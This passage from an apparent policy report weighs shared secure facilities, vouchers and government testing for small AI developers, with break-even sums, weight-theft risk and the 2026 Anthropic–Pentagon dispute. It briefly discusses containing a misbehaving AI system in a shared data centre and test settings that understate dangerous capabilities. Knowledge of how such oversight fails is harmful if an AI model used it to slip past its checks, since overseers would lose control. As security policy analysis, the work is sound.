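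The right does not guarantee a place in a sandbox. The authority may apply selection criteria as long as they are fair and public, and the Act sets no minimum number of places, so a country could comply with a sandbox for a dozen firms. Governments can easily promise legal advice to every firm that qualifies, because one official can help several firms. They can't easily promise every firm chips or guarded racks, which is probably why South Korea ran a competition.

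The Korean ministry chose among applicants based on performance, usefulness and effect on the national industry. If officials instead wanted to choose based on how dangerous the applicants' models were, they would first need someone to test the models.

An institute could combine the two methods. Suppose it can carry out 12 thorough tests a year and 40 small developers apply. If it took them in order of application, the last would wait more than three years. It could instead give every applicant a quick automated test of about three days, which would take one team about 120 working days. Another team could then spend the year thoroughly testing the 12 models with the most worrying results. Alder would have a right to the quick test but would get the thorough one only if the institute selected its model.

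Selecting companies by competition creates a further problem when the government supplies security. The Korean teams that lost their places also lost their chips, and Ryu ruled out special help for Motif, according to Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?* (2026). Losing chips slows a company down but doesn't expose anyone else to harm. But if the government had been keeping the teams' unreleased models in a secure enclave, the August cut would have sent the highest-scoring model on the international benchmark back to a start-up's own machines. A government that runs such an enclave would need a separate rule letting a company that loses the competition keep its model there until it has somewhere safe to move it.

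## Whether shared supply costs less than each developer's own

A government that builds a secure data centre or writes a set of tests for dangerous capabilities pays most of the cost before the first developer uses it. If twenty developers use it, each one's share of that cost is small. If only three do, the government would probably have done better to help them arrange their own protection. In either case, each developer still has to pay for things it can't share, such as chips and the work of moving in.

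### Costs paid once and costs paid for every user

A facility's design only has to be paid for once. After engineers have worked out where the one-way links go and proved that the checking devices follow their rules, they can use the same drawings for a second building. Developers can share vetted guards only up to a point, because one night shift can watch two neighboring halls but not ten. If a biologist spends a year writing questions about pathogens, testers can use them on every developer's model, at least until the questions leak.

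Developers can't share chips in this way. Alder would need the same number of chips in a shared facility as in a private one, so it would spend the same on them. Chips are also most of the cost. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries, and computing equipment accounted for the large majority of the capital cost. Sharing walls and guards would therefore leave most of Alder's spending unchanged.

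Integration also costs money for every user. Alder would have to adapt its training programs to the facility's machines, decide which staff may enter, and agree with the operator on who does what in an emergency. The next developer would have different programs and staff, so it would have to do the same work.

The computing for each test is also a separate cost, because testers learn little about one company's model by running another's. AISI found that tests of agents need large token budgets, which makes this cost more significant.

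### The number of developers a facility needs

Suppose that *n* developers need the same level of protection. If each arranges its own, together they spend *n* times the cost of one developer's security. If they share a facility, somebody pays its fixed cost once, and every developer pays for integration and loses something through delay. Sharing is cheaper when

fixed cost + *n* × (integration + delay) < *n* × own security

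which is the same as

*n* > fixed cost ÷ (own security − integration − delay)

The bracketed term is what each developer saves by sharing. Strict security slows research at any facility, so "delay" here means only the extra time lost by using the shared one.

The following figures are invented and cover five years. Alder would spend $200 million on its own security, which would be somewhat stronger than the SL3 package priced earlier at $25 million a year. A shared facility would cost $1 billion to build and run, because it has to hold several companies' machines and protect the tenants from each other as well as from thieves. Each developer would also spend $30 million on integration and lose $50 million to delay.

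Each developer then saves $200 million − $30 million − $50 million, or $120 million. The facility costs $1 billion, so nine developers must use it for their total savings to exceed its cost. Eight would save only $960 million. If the operator could reduce the cost of delay from $50 million to $20 million, each developer would save $150 million and seven would be enough.

With nine tenants, the operator could recover the $1 billion by charging each about $111 million, which is $9 million less than each would spend on its own security. But the first tenant would have to trust that eight more were coming. If the government charges nothing, each tenant saves $120 million, even when there are only three tenants and the facility costs more than it saves overall. Applications for a free facility are therefore not evidence that it is worth building.

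Once a facility has been built, a government could sensibly keep it open even if it should not have built it, because the construction money has already been spent. If $600 million of the $1 billion went on construction and $400 million on five years of running costs, only four new tenants would be needed to justify keeping it open for another five years.

### What a delay costs

A published estimate can replace the invented cost of delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a 100-megawatt American data centre, worth roughly $10 billion over its lifetime, loses about $550 million of that value if it opens a year late and about $178 million if it opens three months late. In their model, the one-year delay costs more than a doubling of electricity prices or the loss of the usual state tax incentives, but the three-month delay costs less than either. A centre of this size with Nvidia's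 Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, and a late start postpones that income.

A loss of $178 million in three months is about $2 million a day. At that rate, the hypothetical $50 million would cover less than four weeks of losses.

| Cost of delay per developer | Equivalent late opening at 100 megawatts | Saving per developer | Developers needed |
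|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10 days | $150 million | 7 |
| $50 million | 26 days | $120 million | 9 |
| $100 million | 51 days | $70 million | 15 |
| $150 million | 77 days | $20 million | 50 |
| $178 million | Three months | None; a loss of $8 million | No number is enough |

The estimate is for a data centre that opens late, whereas Alder could keep working on its old machines while engineers prepared its place in the facility. Alder might also be much smaller. If the loss is proportional to size, a three-month delay would cost a 10-megawatt developer only about $18 million, and seven developers would again be enough. But an estimate based on the value of a data centre probably leaves out some of what a developer loses when a rival releases a better model first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant information is private, and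 they put more weight on the trends than on any single figure.

A shared facility could also save time. In their estimates, a typical American project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, and a British one takes 34. If a government already had a finished building with power, and Alder could start there three months sooner than in its own building, the cost of delay would become a gain of $178 million. Each developer of that size would save $348 million, and the savings of three would cover the facility's cost.

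To offer entrants an early start, the government would have to connect the power and keep places empty before it knew who would want them. That is expensive, but entrants might then come for the early start and accept the security that comes with it.

### Whether enough developers exist

Some candidates would refuse a place because of the rules or because they distrusted the operator. If 60% accepted, a facility that needed nine tenants would need 15 candidates. All 15 would have to lack good protection and be building models dangerous enough to justify the expense.

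Few countries seem likely to have 15 such developers. South Korea's national project began with five teams, only one of them led by a start-up. Britain's first large awards of computing time went to six companies, several of which make specialised models that may not need this level of security. In August 2025, METR counted eleven companies with policies on weight security, including established laboratories.

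The distribution of chips supports the same conclusion. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025 and the European Union less than 5%. They found no major publicly known concentration of operating AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea. A national facility in most of these places would have trouble finding nine tenants, though an American one might find them if the field keeps growing.

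Several countries could build a facility together. The same paper recommends that democracies do joint research on the safety and security of frontier models, and a jointly owned facility would go further. It would have more potential tenants, but its owners would have to agree on whose citizens could work there and whose intelligence agencies could inspect it. Negotiating this might cause enough delay to outweigh the benefit of extra tenants.

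The number of developers needed also depends on the level of security. At SL3, Alder can buy much of what it needs from ordinary suppliers, so the shared facility has to compete with them. At SL5, Alder would have to build something close to the shared facility on its own. If Alder's facility and the shared one each cost $1 billion, and integration and delay cost the same as before, each developer would save $920 million by sharing, and two developers would be enough. IFP estimates that full-size SL5 sites would cost tens of billions of dollars, so an entrant is even less likely to be able to build one alone. Sharing is therefore easiest to justify at the highest level of security, although fewer developers need that level.

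A government could replace the invented $200 million with an estimate based on what applicants say they spent on security last year, including the salaries of engineers who work on it part of the time. It would have to check their answers, because applicants might exaggerate to make the shared facility look cheaper by comparison.

### Why tests are easier to share

Sharing a test set saves money with far fewer users than sharing a building does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a good set of biological and cyber tests costs $20 million to write, whoever writes it, and that connecting a model to the government's test system costs the developer $1 million. Computing costs the same either way. Each developer that uses the government's set saves $19 million, so two developers together save more than the $20 million the government spends writing it.

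This assumes Alder would otherwise write all the tests itself. It could instead hire a private testing firm, which also spreads the cost of its tests over its customers. If a firm with ten customers charged Alder $3 million, using the government's tests would save Alder only $2 million, and the government would need ten users to break even. Where developers can buy testing privately, the private price matters more than the cost of writing every test themselves.

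Prices from neighbouring fields are a poor guide to that price. Estimates of what outside certification costs a small American defence supplier range from $105,000 to $593,800, but the assessor is checking office computers and paperwork. Alder also couldn't get a price by dividing AISI's budget by the number of models it has tested, because the budget also pays for research and free software. The useful comparison would be two quotes for the same job, with the same areas of danger, the same access to a helpful-only model and the same token budget.

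Each test also risks leaking the questions. If each test had a 5% chance of causing a leak that forced the government to rewrite the $20 million set, the expected cost of every test would rise by $1 million. If private tests cost $3 million each, this would halve the saving per test and double the number of users needed to break even, to 20.

### One large breach or several small ones

Two facilities can cost the same but protect developers differently. Suppose nine developers each hold a model whose theft would do $2 billion of harm, and any site, shared or private, has a 1% chance of a breach each year. A breach of the shared site exposes all nine models.

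Nine private sites: 9 × 1% × $2 billion = $180 million a year

One shared site: 1% × (9 × $2 billion) = $180 million a year

The expected losses are equal. With separate sites and independent risks, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 8.6%, and nearly always only one model would be exposed. With a shared site, the chance is only 1%, but the loss is $18 billion. That may be much harder for society to bear than nine losses of $2 billion spread over a century, because the same police, hospitals and security engineers would have to deal with all of it at once.

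The sums above treat each theft as a separate $2 billion of harm. That is right if one model can help make a pathogen and another can break into power stations. But if all nine models are good at the same kind of cyberattack, a thief who has one gains little from the other eight, so the harm is about $2 billion whether one model is stolen or all nine are.

Nine private sites: 8.6% × $2 billion = about $173 million a year

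One shared site: 1% × $2 billion = $20 million a year

Keeping similar models behind one good security system is much safer than spreading them across nine equally good ones, because a thief has one place to try instead of nine. It is like replacing the nine stretches of sea wall on Hirshleifer's island with one.

Sabotage is different because an intruder who alters nine models harms the customers of all nine, even if the models are alike. Accidents can also spread this way. In a July 2026 paper on national resilience to AI accidents, RAND describes the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to its customers in 2024. The update crashed Windows computers so badly that people had to repair them by hand, and it cost American firms more than $5 billion and the world about $13 billion. Those customers had separate offices and computers but shared a supplier. A shared AI facility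 that sent a bad update to every tenant's machines could similarly stop all nine developers at once.

Both comparisons assume that the shared site and a private one are equally hard to breach. The shared site could be harder, since $1 billion buys better engineers and guards than $200 million does. But it would also attract more attackers, because a break-in yields nine models. The shared site is worse on average once its yearly chance of a breach passes 1% if the models are different, but only above about 8.6% if they are similar.

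Tenants can also endanger each other. A careless contractor at one company might let an intruder into the building and endanger the other eight. Security researchers call this a security externality. RAND recounts that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, scholars worried that firms in a connected system would not invest in protection if they expected others to leave a way in. The facility's operator can manage this risk better than nine separate firms can, because it can set one standard and expel a tenant that breaks it. However, expulsion would return a dangerous model to the company least able to secure it.

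Separating the tenants reduces the largest loss, provided that the operator can also act on one tenant at a time. RAND warns that the activity of one customer's misbehaving AI system is hard to pick out from other customers' work in a shared data centre. An operator who can't isolate it may have to shut down or disconnect the whole centre. RAND recommends investing in ways to map and stop individual systems. These would add to the $1 billion, but without them an emergency involving one tenant could interrupt service for all of them.

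### A commercial cloud with high security

A cloud company, rather than a government, could build the shared facility and sell places to banks, drug companies and government agencies as well as AI developers. If 25 customers split the hypothetical $1 billion cost equally, each would pay $40 million, before any profit for the company. Alder's total cost, including integration and delay, would be $120 million, compared with $200 million for its own security. The saving would be the same even if only a few of the customers were new AI developers.

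This would solve the shortage of tenants, but Alder might still not buy. On the earlier figures, it has a 15% chance each year of a theft that would cost it $100 million. Even perfect protection would be worth only $75 million to Alder over five years, so it would turn down a price of $120 million and leave outsiders to bear the risk. The cloud company would expect this and might never build the facility.

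The government could create the demand by requiring high security by law or by becoming the first large customer. American agencies already pay companies for classified clouds, although these do not meet SL5. If one of these companies opened a separate section to AI developers, the agencies would already have paid for some of the design work and staff training. The company would still have to adapt the site for training AI models.

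Entrants could also build a facility together without the government. RAND notes that scholars writing after 2001 recommended business coalitions for risks that pass from firm to firm, and that their suggestions included protection from antitrust law. On the first set of figures, nine rivals with the same need would gain $80 million in total, or less than $9 million each. That is a small gain for negotiating with eight competitors and trusting all of them to stay for five years.

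### Vouchers for private security and testing

A voucher is money that a developer can spend only with approved suppliers. Unlike a cash grant, it can't be spent on chips. The government spends nothing on developers that never appear, so vouchers suit a country with two or three entrants. The following table includes integration and delay in the cost of the shared facility, and assumes that a voucher covers the full $200 million cost of a developer's own security.

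| Developers | Vouchers | Shared facility | Cheaper overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $600 million | $1.24 billion | Vouchers |
| 6 | $1.2 billion | $1.48 billion | Vouchers |
| 9 | $1.8 billion | $1.72 billion | Shared facility |
| 15 | $3 billion | $2.2 billion | Shared facility |

A finance ministry might still prefer the facility, because it would pay $1 billion for it and $1.2 billion for six vouchers. Building would save the ministry $200 million but raise the total cost to everyone by $280 million, because the developers would bear the costs of integration and delay. Officials who look only at their own budget will therefore tend to build too soon, and the developers may then decline to move in because of the costs the ministry left out.

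If only a few suppliers are good enough, suddenly introducing vouchers may raise suppliers' prices more than it raises the amount of security. The government can reduce this problem by paying for training and approving more suppliers over time. A voucher also doesn't compensate Alder for slower research, so Alder may leave it unused, just as it might refuse a free enclave.

With testing, Alder might choose the most lenient approved firm, which would give testers who want repeat business a reason to be lenient. A government could let Alder pay with a voucher but choose the tester itself, perhaps at random from a list. It would also need to see the full results, so that Alder could not pay for three tests and report only the best one. Even then, a private tester would usually lack the secret intelligence about attackers that a state testing team can use.

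Free public testing might drive private testers out of business. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that the market undersupplies AI assurance, meaning independent checks of whether AI systems are safe and work as claimed, and that the federal government can provide more funding than philanthropy can. It cites the National Institutes of Health, whose research grants increased biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. This example is good support for funding research on test methods, which private testers could then use, but weaker support for free tests, because a firm that charges $3 million for the same service would lose its customers. A government that wants both free tests and private testers could reserve the free tests for small developers and leave richer ones to pay.

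Alternatively, a government could offer faster permits in return for security. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend this kind of exchange for things such as clean energy or investment in the grid, and advise governments not to spend scarce public money on a lucrative industry. They estimate that opening a 100-megawatt data centre three months sooner is worth $178 million, which would pay for most of a $200 million security bill with little public spending. But their advice is about attracting data centres, so it doesn't rule out spending to prevent harm to outsiders. Faster permits also do little for entrants too small to build a data centre, which are the most likely to need help.

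### How large the benefits would have to be

All these comparisons are meant to find the cheapest way to provide the protection, assuming developers will get it one way or another. But Alder would not buy it if left alone. The government then has to decide whether the protection would prevent enough harm to justify its cost, and nobody can estimate that harm with confidence.

Break-even analysis calculates how large a benefit would have to be to cover the cost, rather than predicting the benefit, so readers can judge whether a benefit that large is believable. RAND applied this method to public spending in March 2026. According to the summary in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), RAND examined whether a major national investment in research and development on trustworthy AI could be worth its cost under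 a range of plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs. In an October 2025 report, RAND had used similar reasoning to examine what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs.

The same method works for the invented facility. With nine tenants, it costs $1.72 billion over five years including integration and delay, or $344 million a year. If each theft does $2 billion of separate harm, the facility has to prevent 0.172 thefts a year:

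$344 million ÷ $2 billion = 0.172

Divided among nine developers, that is a cut of 1.9 percentage points in each one's yearly chance of theft. Entrants start at 15%, so this is a small reduction to expect from a building with armed guards and one-way links. If a theft did $200 million of harm, the facility would have to cut each developer's risk by 19 points, which is impossible when the risk is 15%. If a theft did $20 billion of harm, a cut of 0.2 points would be enough.

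People who disagree about how much harm a theft would do can therefore still agree on whether to support the facility. Someone who expects $1 billion of harm and someone who expects $10 billion should both support it if they accept that it would cut each entrant's risk by four points. Both should reconsider once free models can do the same things.

RAND's analysis doesn't show whether a government should build such a facility, because it deals with research. Unlike research, a facility needs a minimum number of tenants, so research could be worth the money even if a facility weren't. The method also doesn't help a government choose between a shared facility, a commercial cloud and vouchers if all three would prevent the same harm. In that case the government should choose the cheapest, and a country with only three entrants should probably start with vouchers.

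## What developers come to depend on

A free place in a shared facility may save Alder money, but leaving could be expensive once its engineers have adapted their programs to the facility's machines and the company has given up its old racks. The government could then ask for more than it did at the start. Economists call this hold-up, a supplier's power to worsen the terms once the customer can no longer leave cheaply.

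If moving out would cost Alder $40 million, mostly in lost research time, it would do better to accept any demand that costs it less than that. (This figure is invented, like the others for Alder.) The government might ask for something other than money, such as free use of the model, the removal of a safeguard, or a say in who else may buy it.

A developer that expects hold-up may refuse the government's offer. In the earlier example, Alder needed just over $2 million a year to accept a place in a free SL3 enclave. If it sees a 10% chance each year of a demand that costs it the full $40 million, it needs another $4 million a year. The government has to pay this extra amount even if it never intends to abuse its position, unless it can convince Alder that it won't.

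No developer is known to depend on a government enclave yet. The closest evidence comes from a 2026 dispute in which the government was a developer's customer rather than its host.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Defense Department, now the Department of War, gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

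In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the department six months to replace them. Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company.

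The government argued that it could not let a supplier decide which lawful operations to support. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that a senior official complained that the two forbidden categories had a large grey area, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. According to Fortune (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the leadership was alarmed that it might be "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". Until recently, Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified work.

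Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Both sides were in effect complaining of hold-up. The department feared that its only supplier could refuse it in an emergency. But the restrictions were two years old, and the department, not Anthropic, wanted to change the terms. The department's conduct suggests that the designation was partly a bargaining tool. The day after Hegseth signed it, Michael emailed Anthropic about a revised contract and wrote "we are very close here".

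The courts have disagreed, partly because the department used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that the first law covers sabotage by an adversary, which did not describe Anthropic. She wrote that the department could still choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties.

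On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation whatever the motive. The majority also found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that under the ruling a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

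On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request in November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

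### What the dispute means for a tenant

Anthropic could refuse and stay in business because it had other customers and kept its own weights and machines. It still feared losing at least half of its defence-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026. The appeals court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. The same order could stop Alder's whole business if its only running copy were in a government building.

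Putting the building under a friendlier department would not help much, because the president's order applied to every agency. The Treasury, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs were among those that cut access. NNSA sent Anthropic stop-work orders, although the dispute was with a different department.

Courts may also act too slowly for a small company. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures 27 days after the president's order, which is quick for a court. But Alder might lose many customers in that time without its model, and the Washington court refused to suspend the second designation.

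The dispute also shows how long it takes to leave a supplier. The Pentagon missed its own deadline at the end of August, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, a Spanish version of a BBC report. Claude was deeply embedded in Maven, the department's main system for organising intelligence. A source close to Palantir, which runs Maven, told Scientific American that the hard part of replacing a model is rewiring everything people have built around it, while the swap itself is simple. The department confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products about eight months after the designation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Alder would have far less money for a move and would have to move its whole training operation.

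This case was unusual because Anthropic was a military supplier, the country was at war, and the two sides had argued in the press for weeks. A government might never treat a tenant that sold nothing to the military this way. But Alder has to judge the risk before it moves in, and a later government may behave differently.

### Terms to settle before moving in

Alder should get the government's promises in writing before it signs, while its bargaining position is best. The hypothetical shared facility costs $400 million to run for five years, or about $9 million a year for each of its nine tenants, which gives a rough price for each promise.

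| Term | What the government promises | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Exit terms | A year's notice, return of the weights on encrypted drives, erasure of every other copy, and help with the move | About $9 million for the notice year, plus staff for the move |
| Guaranteed service period | A place for five years | About $27 million if the model stops being dangerous after two years and the place is then wasted |
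| Published admission rules | Written grounds for admitting and removing tenants, and the right to stay during an appeal | About $4.5 million for a six-month appeal, and less freedom to choose tenants |

Exit terms can also endanger outsiders. If Alder left an SL3 site and went back to SL2, the expected harm to others would rise by $200 million a year. The contract could let Alder move only to a site with equal protection, but then Alder could leave only if another such site existed.

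A guarantee also needs funding. American agencies generally can't commit funds that Congress has not yet provided, so Congress would have to set aside several years' running costs at the start. An informal assurance is less reliable, as CAISSI's rapid loss of two directors suggests. To waste less money, the government could end the guarantee early once anyone can download an equally capable model.

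The Washington court accepted that the government could exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections afterwards. Alder should therefore get the right to a hearing before removal written into its contract, rather than rely on the constitution for it. Even then, the government might break the contract and pay compensation, which would not bring back customers who had already left.

Published rules would also give Alder evidence if officials removed it for what it had said in public. They would help some undeserving companies too, because a company can change what it does to meet a written rule. Officials would probably want an exception for emergencies, but if it let them remove a tenant without giving reasons, the other rules would be almost worthless.

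### Who could reach hosted weights

A developer that gives someone else a running copy of its model loses most of its control over that copy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not open, change or shut down a Claude model once the department had deployed it. Anthropic also could not see what officials asked the model, and its limits on use existed only as written terms.

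Alder could keep more control by encrypting its weights and holding the key itself. The facility would store only encrypted files. Since a chip can't run an encrypted model, Alder would have to send the key to the chips whenever the model started. With confidential computing, each chip first sends Alder a signed report of the software it is running. Alder checks the report, then sends the key in a form only that chip can read. The report is small enough to pass through even the slow outgoing link of an SL5 site.

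| Route to the weights | Would Alder's key prevent it? |
|---|---|
| An administrator copies the stored files | Yes |
| Police seize the drives | Yes, unless a court orders Alder to hand over the key |
| An expert attacks a chip while the model is running | Not reliably, because current chips are not built to resist physical attack by a state |
| Officials with permission to use the model train another model on its answers | No |
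| The operator turns off the machines or keeps the drives | No |

The key therefore protects Alder well against a dishonest employee but poorly against a determined government that owns the building. It could also hurt Alder's business, because a developer with the key can refuse to restart the model, and that power may count against it under the Washington ruling. National Law Review warns that the government could now call a software company a supply chain risk because the company can cut off customers who don't pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court counted Anthropic's theoretical ability to send updates against it, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate a deployed model. If Alder sold its model to the government, the key might become a reason to exclude it as a supplier.

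Splitting the key would reduce this problem. Alder could divide it into three parts, any two of which unlock the weights, keeping one and giving the others to the operator and an outside trustee. The government could not open the weights alone, Alder could not shut down the model alone, and Alder's bankruptcy would not lock the weights permanently. The trustee would have to be hard for the government to pressure, perhaps a firm in an allied country. Alder would have to pay the trustee and have someone available day and night, because a restart would require two of the three to respond.

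The government has legitimate reasons to inspect the model, such as checking whether an intruder has altered the weights. It can do much of this without a copy, by testing the model through an interface as AISI does. For inspections that need more access, the contract could require Alder's staff to be present and the operator to keep a record that neither side can change.

### Whether free services weaken a developer's own teams

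A government test team works on a model for a few weeks, while a developer's own testers can check it throughout training. If free tests persuade Alder's managers not to hire testers, nobody at the company will notice a dangerous ability halfway through a run or be able to question the government's findings. Alder likewise needs its own security staff, because an enclave protects the weights inside it but not the laptops that hold the company's training methods. Economists say public spending crowds out private spending when it leads people to spend less themselves.

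An entrant has little of its own for a free service to displace. Suppose the service is worth $10 million a year and Alder would otherwise spend $1 million on testing. Even if Alder cut its own spending to nothing, it would still get $9 million more testing than before. An established laboratory that would have spent $50 million could cut $10 million from its budget and end up with no extra testing at all. The most that a service can crowd out is

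the smaller of (value of the service, what the developer would have spent)

This argument weakens as Alder grows. Without the free service, Alder might have built a $10 million team by its fifth year.

There is little direct evidence on whether developers do less of their own security and testing when a government supplies it. The American health research grants that ARI cites did not crowd out private investment, but a research grant differs from a free safety team. The companies whose models AISI tests most often still employ their own testers. This is only mildly reassuring, because those companies have published policies that commit them to testing. A government could learn more by asking companies how many security and testing staff they employ when they apply and each year afterwards. It should also keep asking the companies it turned away, to see what happens without the service.

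The remedy is fairly cheap. The government could require Alder to employ at least two people who work alongside the official testers, and could start charging the company as its revenue grows. Two specialists might cost Alder $1 million a year. The official testers would lose some time to teaching, but they would gain colleagues who know the model, which AISI wants anyway.

### When everyone uses the same tests

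People often hope that having several developers makes AI safer, because one company's testers may notice a danger that another's miss. This works only if the testers look in different ways. Suppose that a set of tests has a 10% chance of missing a particular danger. Two sets with unrelated faults would both miss it only 1% of the time. If half of each set's misses have a cause that both sets share, the chance is much higher:

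5% + (5% × 5%) = about 5%

The second set then only halves the risk, when it should have cut it to a tenth.

Shared causes of error are easy to find in AI testing. A fault in how AISI's Inspect software scores answers could affect every institute that uses it. In AISI's work on token budgets, a low cap on tokens made models look far less capable at cyberattack than they were. If every institute had used that cap, they would all have reported similar wrong results, and their agreement would have made the mistake more convincing.

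Separate sets of tests can be riskier than one shared set of the same quality, though, when a single dangerous release is enough to do the harm. Suppose nine developers' models all have the same dangerous ability, and each set of tests has a 10% chance of missing it. If the developers share one set, there is a 10% chance that all nine models pass. If each uses its own set, with unrelated faults, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%.

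The best arrangement is probably to give every model the same good tests and give the most capable models a second set, written by people who have not seen the first. Based on the earlier figures, two developers would be enough to justify one set, and three would be enough to justify both.

A second facility costs much more. Two buildings would need 17 tenants instead of nine. Engineers could save money by using the same drawings twice, but both buildings would then have any fault in the design.

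A second building also doesn't protect Alder from hold-up if the same government owns both. Alder would need a private operator or an allied government, and even an ally may not be independent enough, since the White House asked two American companies to withhold new models from AISI in September. After its break with Anthropic, the Pentagon signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI, but removing Claude still took months because the Pentagon's systems didn't already work with the replacements. To avoid a similar delay, Alder would have to keep its programs running on both suppliers' machines and practise switching between them, which might take a few engineers all year.

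### Whether one national project would be more secure

Some people would go further than sharing a building and merge frontier developers into a single government-led project, often with the Manhattan Project as their model. They argue from Hirshleifer's island that a single project would leave thieves no badly guarded entrant to target. It would also have no rival to fall behind, and so less reason to economise on protection. The government could also vet everyone involved and use its own intelligence about attackers.

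Opponents reply that the project would be an even more valuable target than a shared data centre, because a single breach could give a thief the combined work of every laboratory. A merger would also end the independent tests and second opinions that rival companies can provide. And it would cover only one country, so a thief could turn to developers abroad if they had equally dangerous models.

The risk that an insider leaks the weights depends heavily on how many people can access them. Suppose that three laboratories each give 1,000 people access, and that each person has a one in 10,000 chance in a year of passing the model to a foreign state. The chance that at least one does so is about 26%. Merging the laboratories doesn't change that chance if all 3,000 people keep their access. If only 300 people keep it, the chance falls to 3%. But the laboratories could get the same reduction without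 merging if each limited access to 100 people. A government could require or help them to do this.

Under a single project, there would also be no separate company that could refuse a use of the model and offer to help the government find another supplier, as Anthropic did in February. The project's researchers could still resign. Better security does not settle whether the government should have this much power. People who think elected leaders should decide military uses may welcome it, while those who worry about a government with sole control of the most powerful AI will see it as the main objection.

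In a shared enclave, several developers can use the same guards while keeping separate staff, models and tests. They still depend on one host, so the terms for leaving matter, but they would have more independence than the divisions of a single project.

### A clearinghouse for evaluations

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditing firms and decide which firm audits which model. This would spread testing across several suppliers without letting developers choose their own examiner. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system. The Federation complains that safety claims now rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they select. This is true of most new developers, but it overstates the problem because AISI and CAISI also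 test models.

Under such a system, Alder would pay its fee and the clearinghouse would assign it an accredited auditor, so Alder could not choose a lenient one. If one auditor went out of business or raised its prices, others could take over, so Alder would depend less on any single auditor than it would on a government institute.

The cost to Alder would depend on how many companies joined. Suppose the clearinghouse costs $10 million a year to run, about the same as CAISSI's budget, and each audit costs $3 million. If every member had one audit a year, each would pay $4 million with ten members and $5 million with five. Rising fees could drive out more members, and the careless developers might never join. Congress could pay the fixed $10 million, which would keep the fee at $3 million however many joined, or it could tie fees to revenue so that large laboratories paid part of Alder's bill.

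Everyone would also come to depend on the clearinghouse. The Federation designed it partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence, but the clearinghouse would be a federal body that accredits auditors, so it would face the same political pressure. A president who disliked an auditor's findings could press the clearinghouse to withdraw that firm's accreditation. Accrediting auditors for fixed terms, and requiring written reasons for ending accreditation early, would make this harder but would also slow the removal of bad auditors.

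Common standards bring back the problem of shared blind spots. The Federation wants clear minimum benchmarks for auditors, and firms that compete on price will tend to do only the minimum. The clearinghouse could require each auditor to write some of its own tests and keep them secret from the other firms. It could also send the most capable models to two auditors, which would cost about $3 million more per model.
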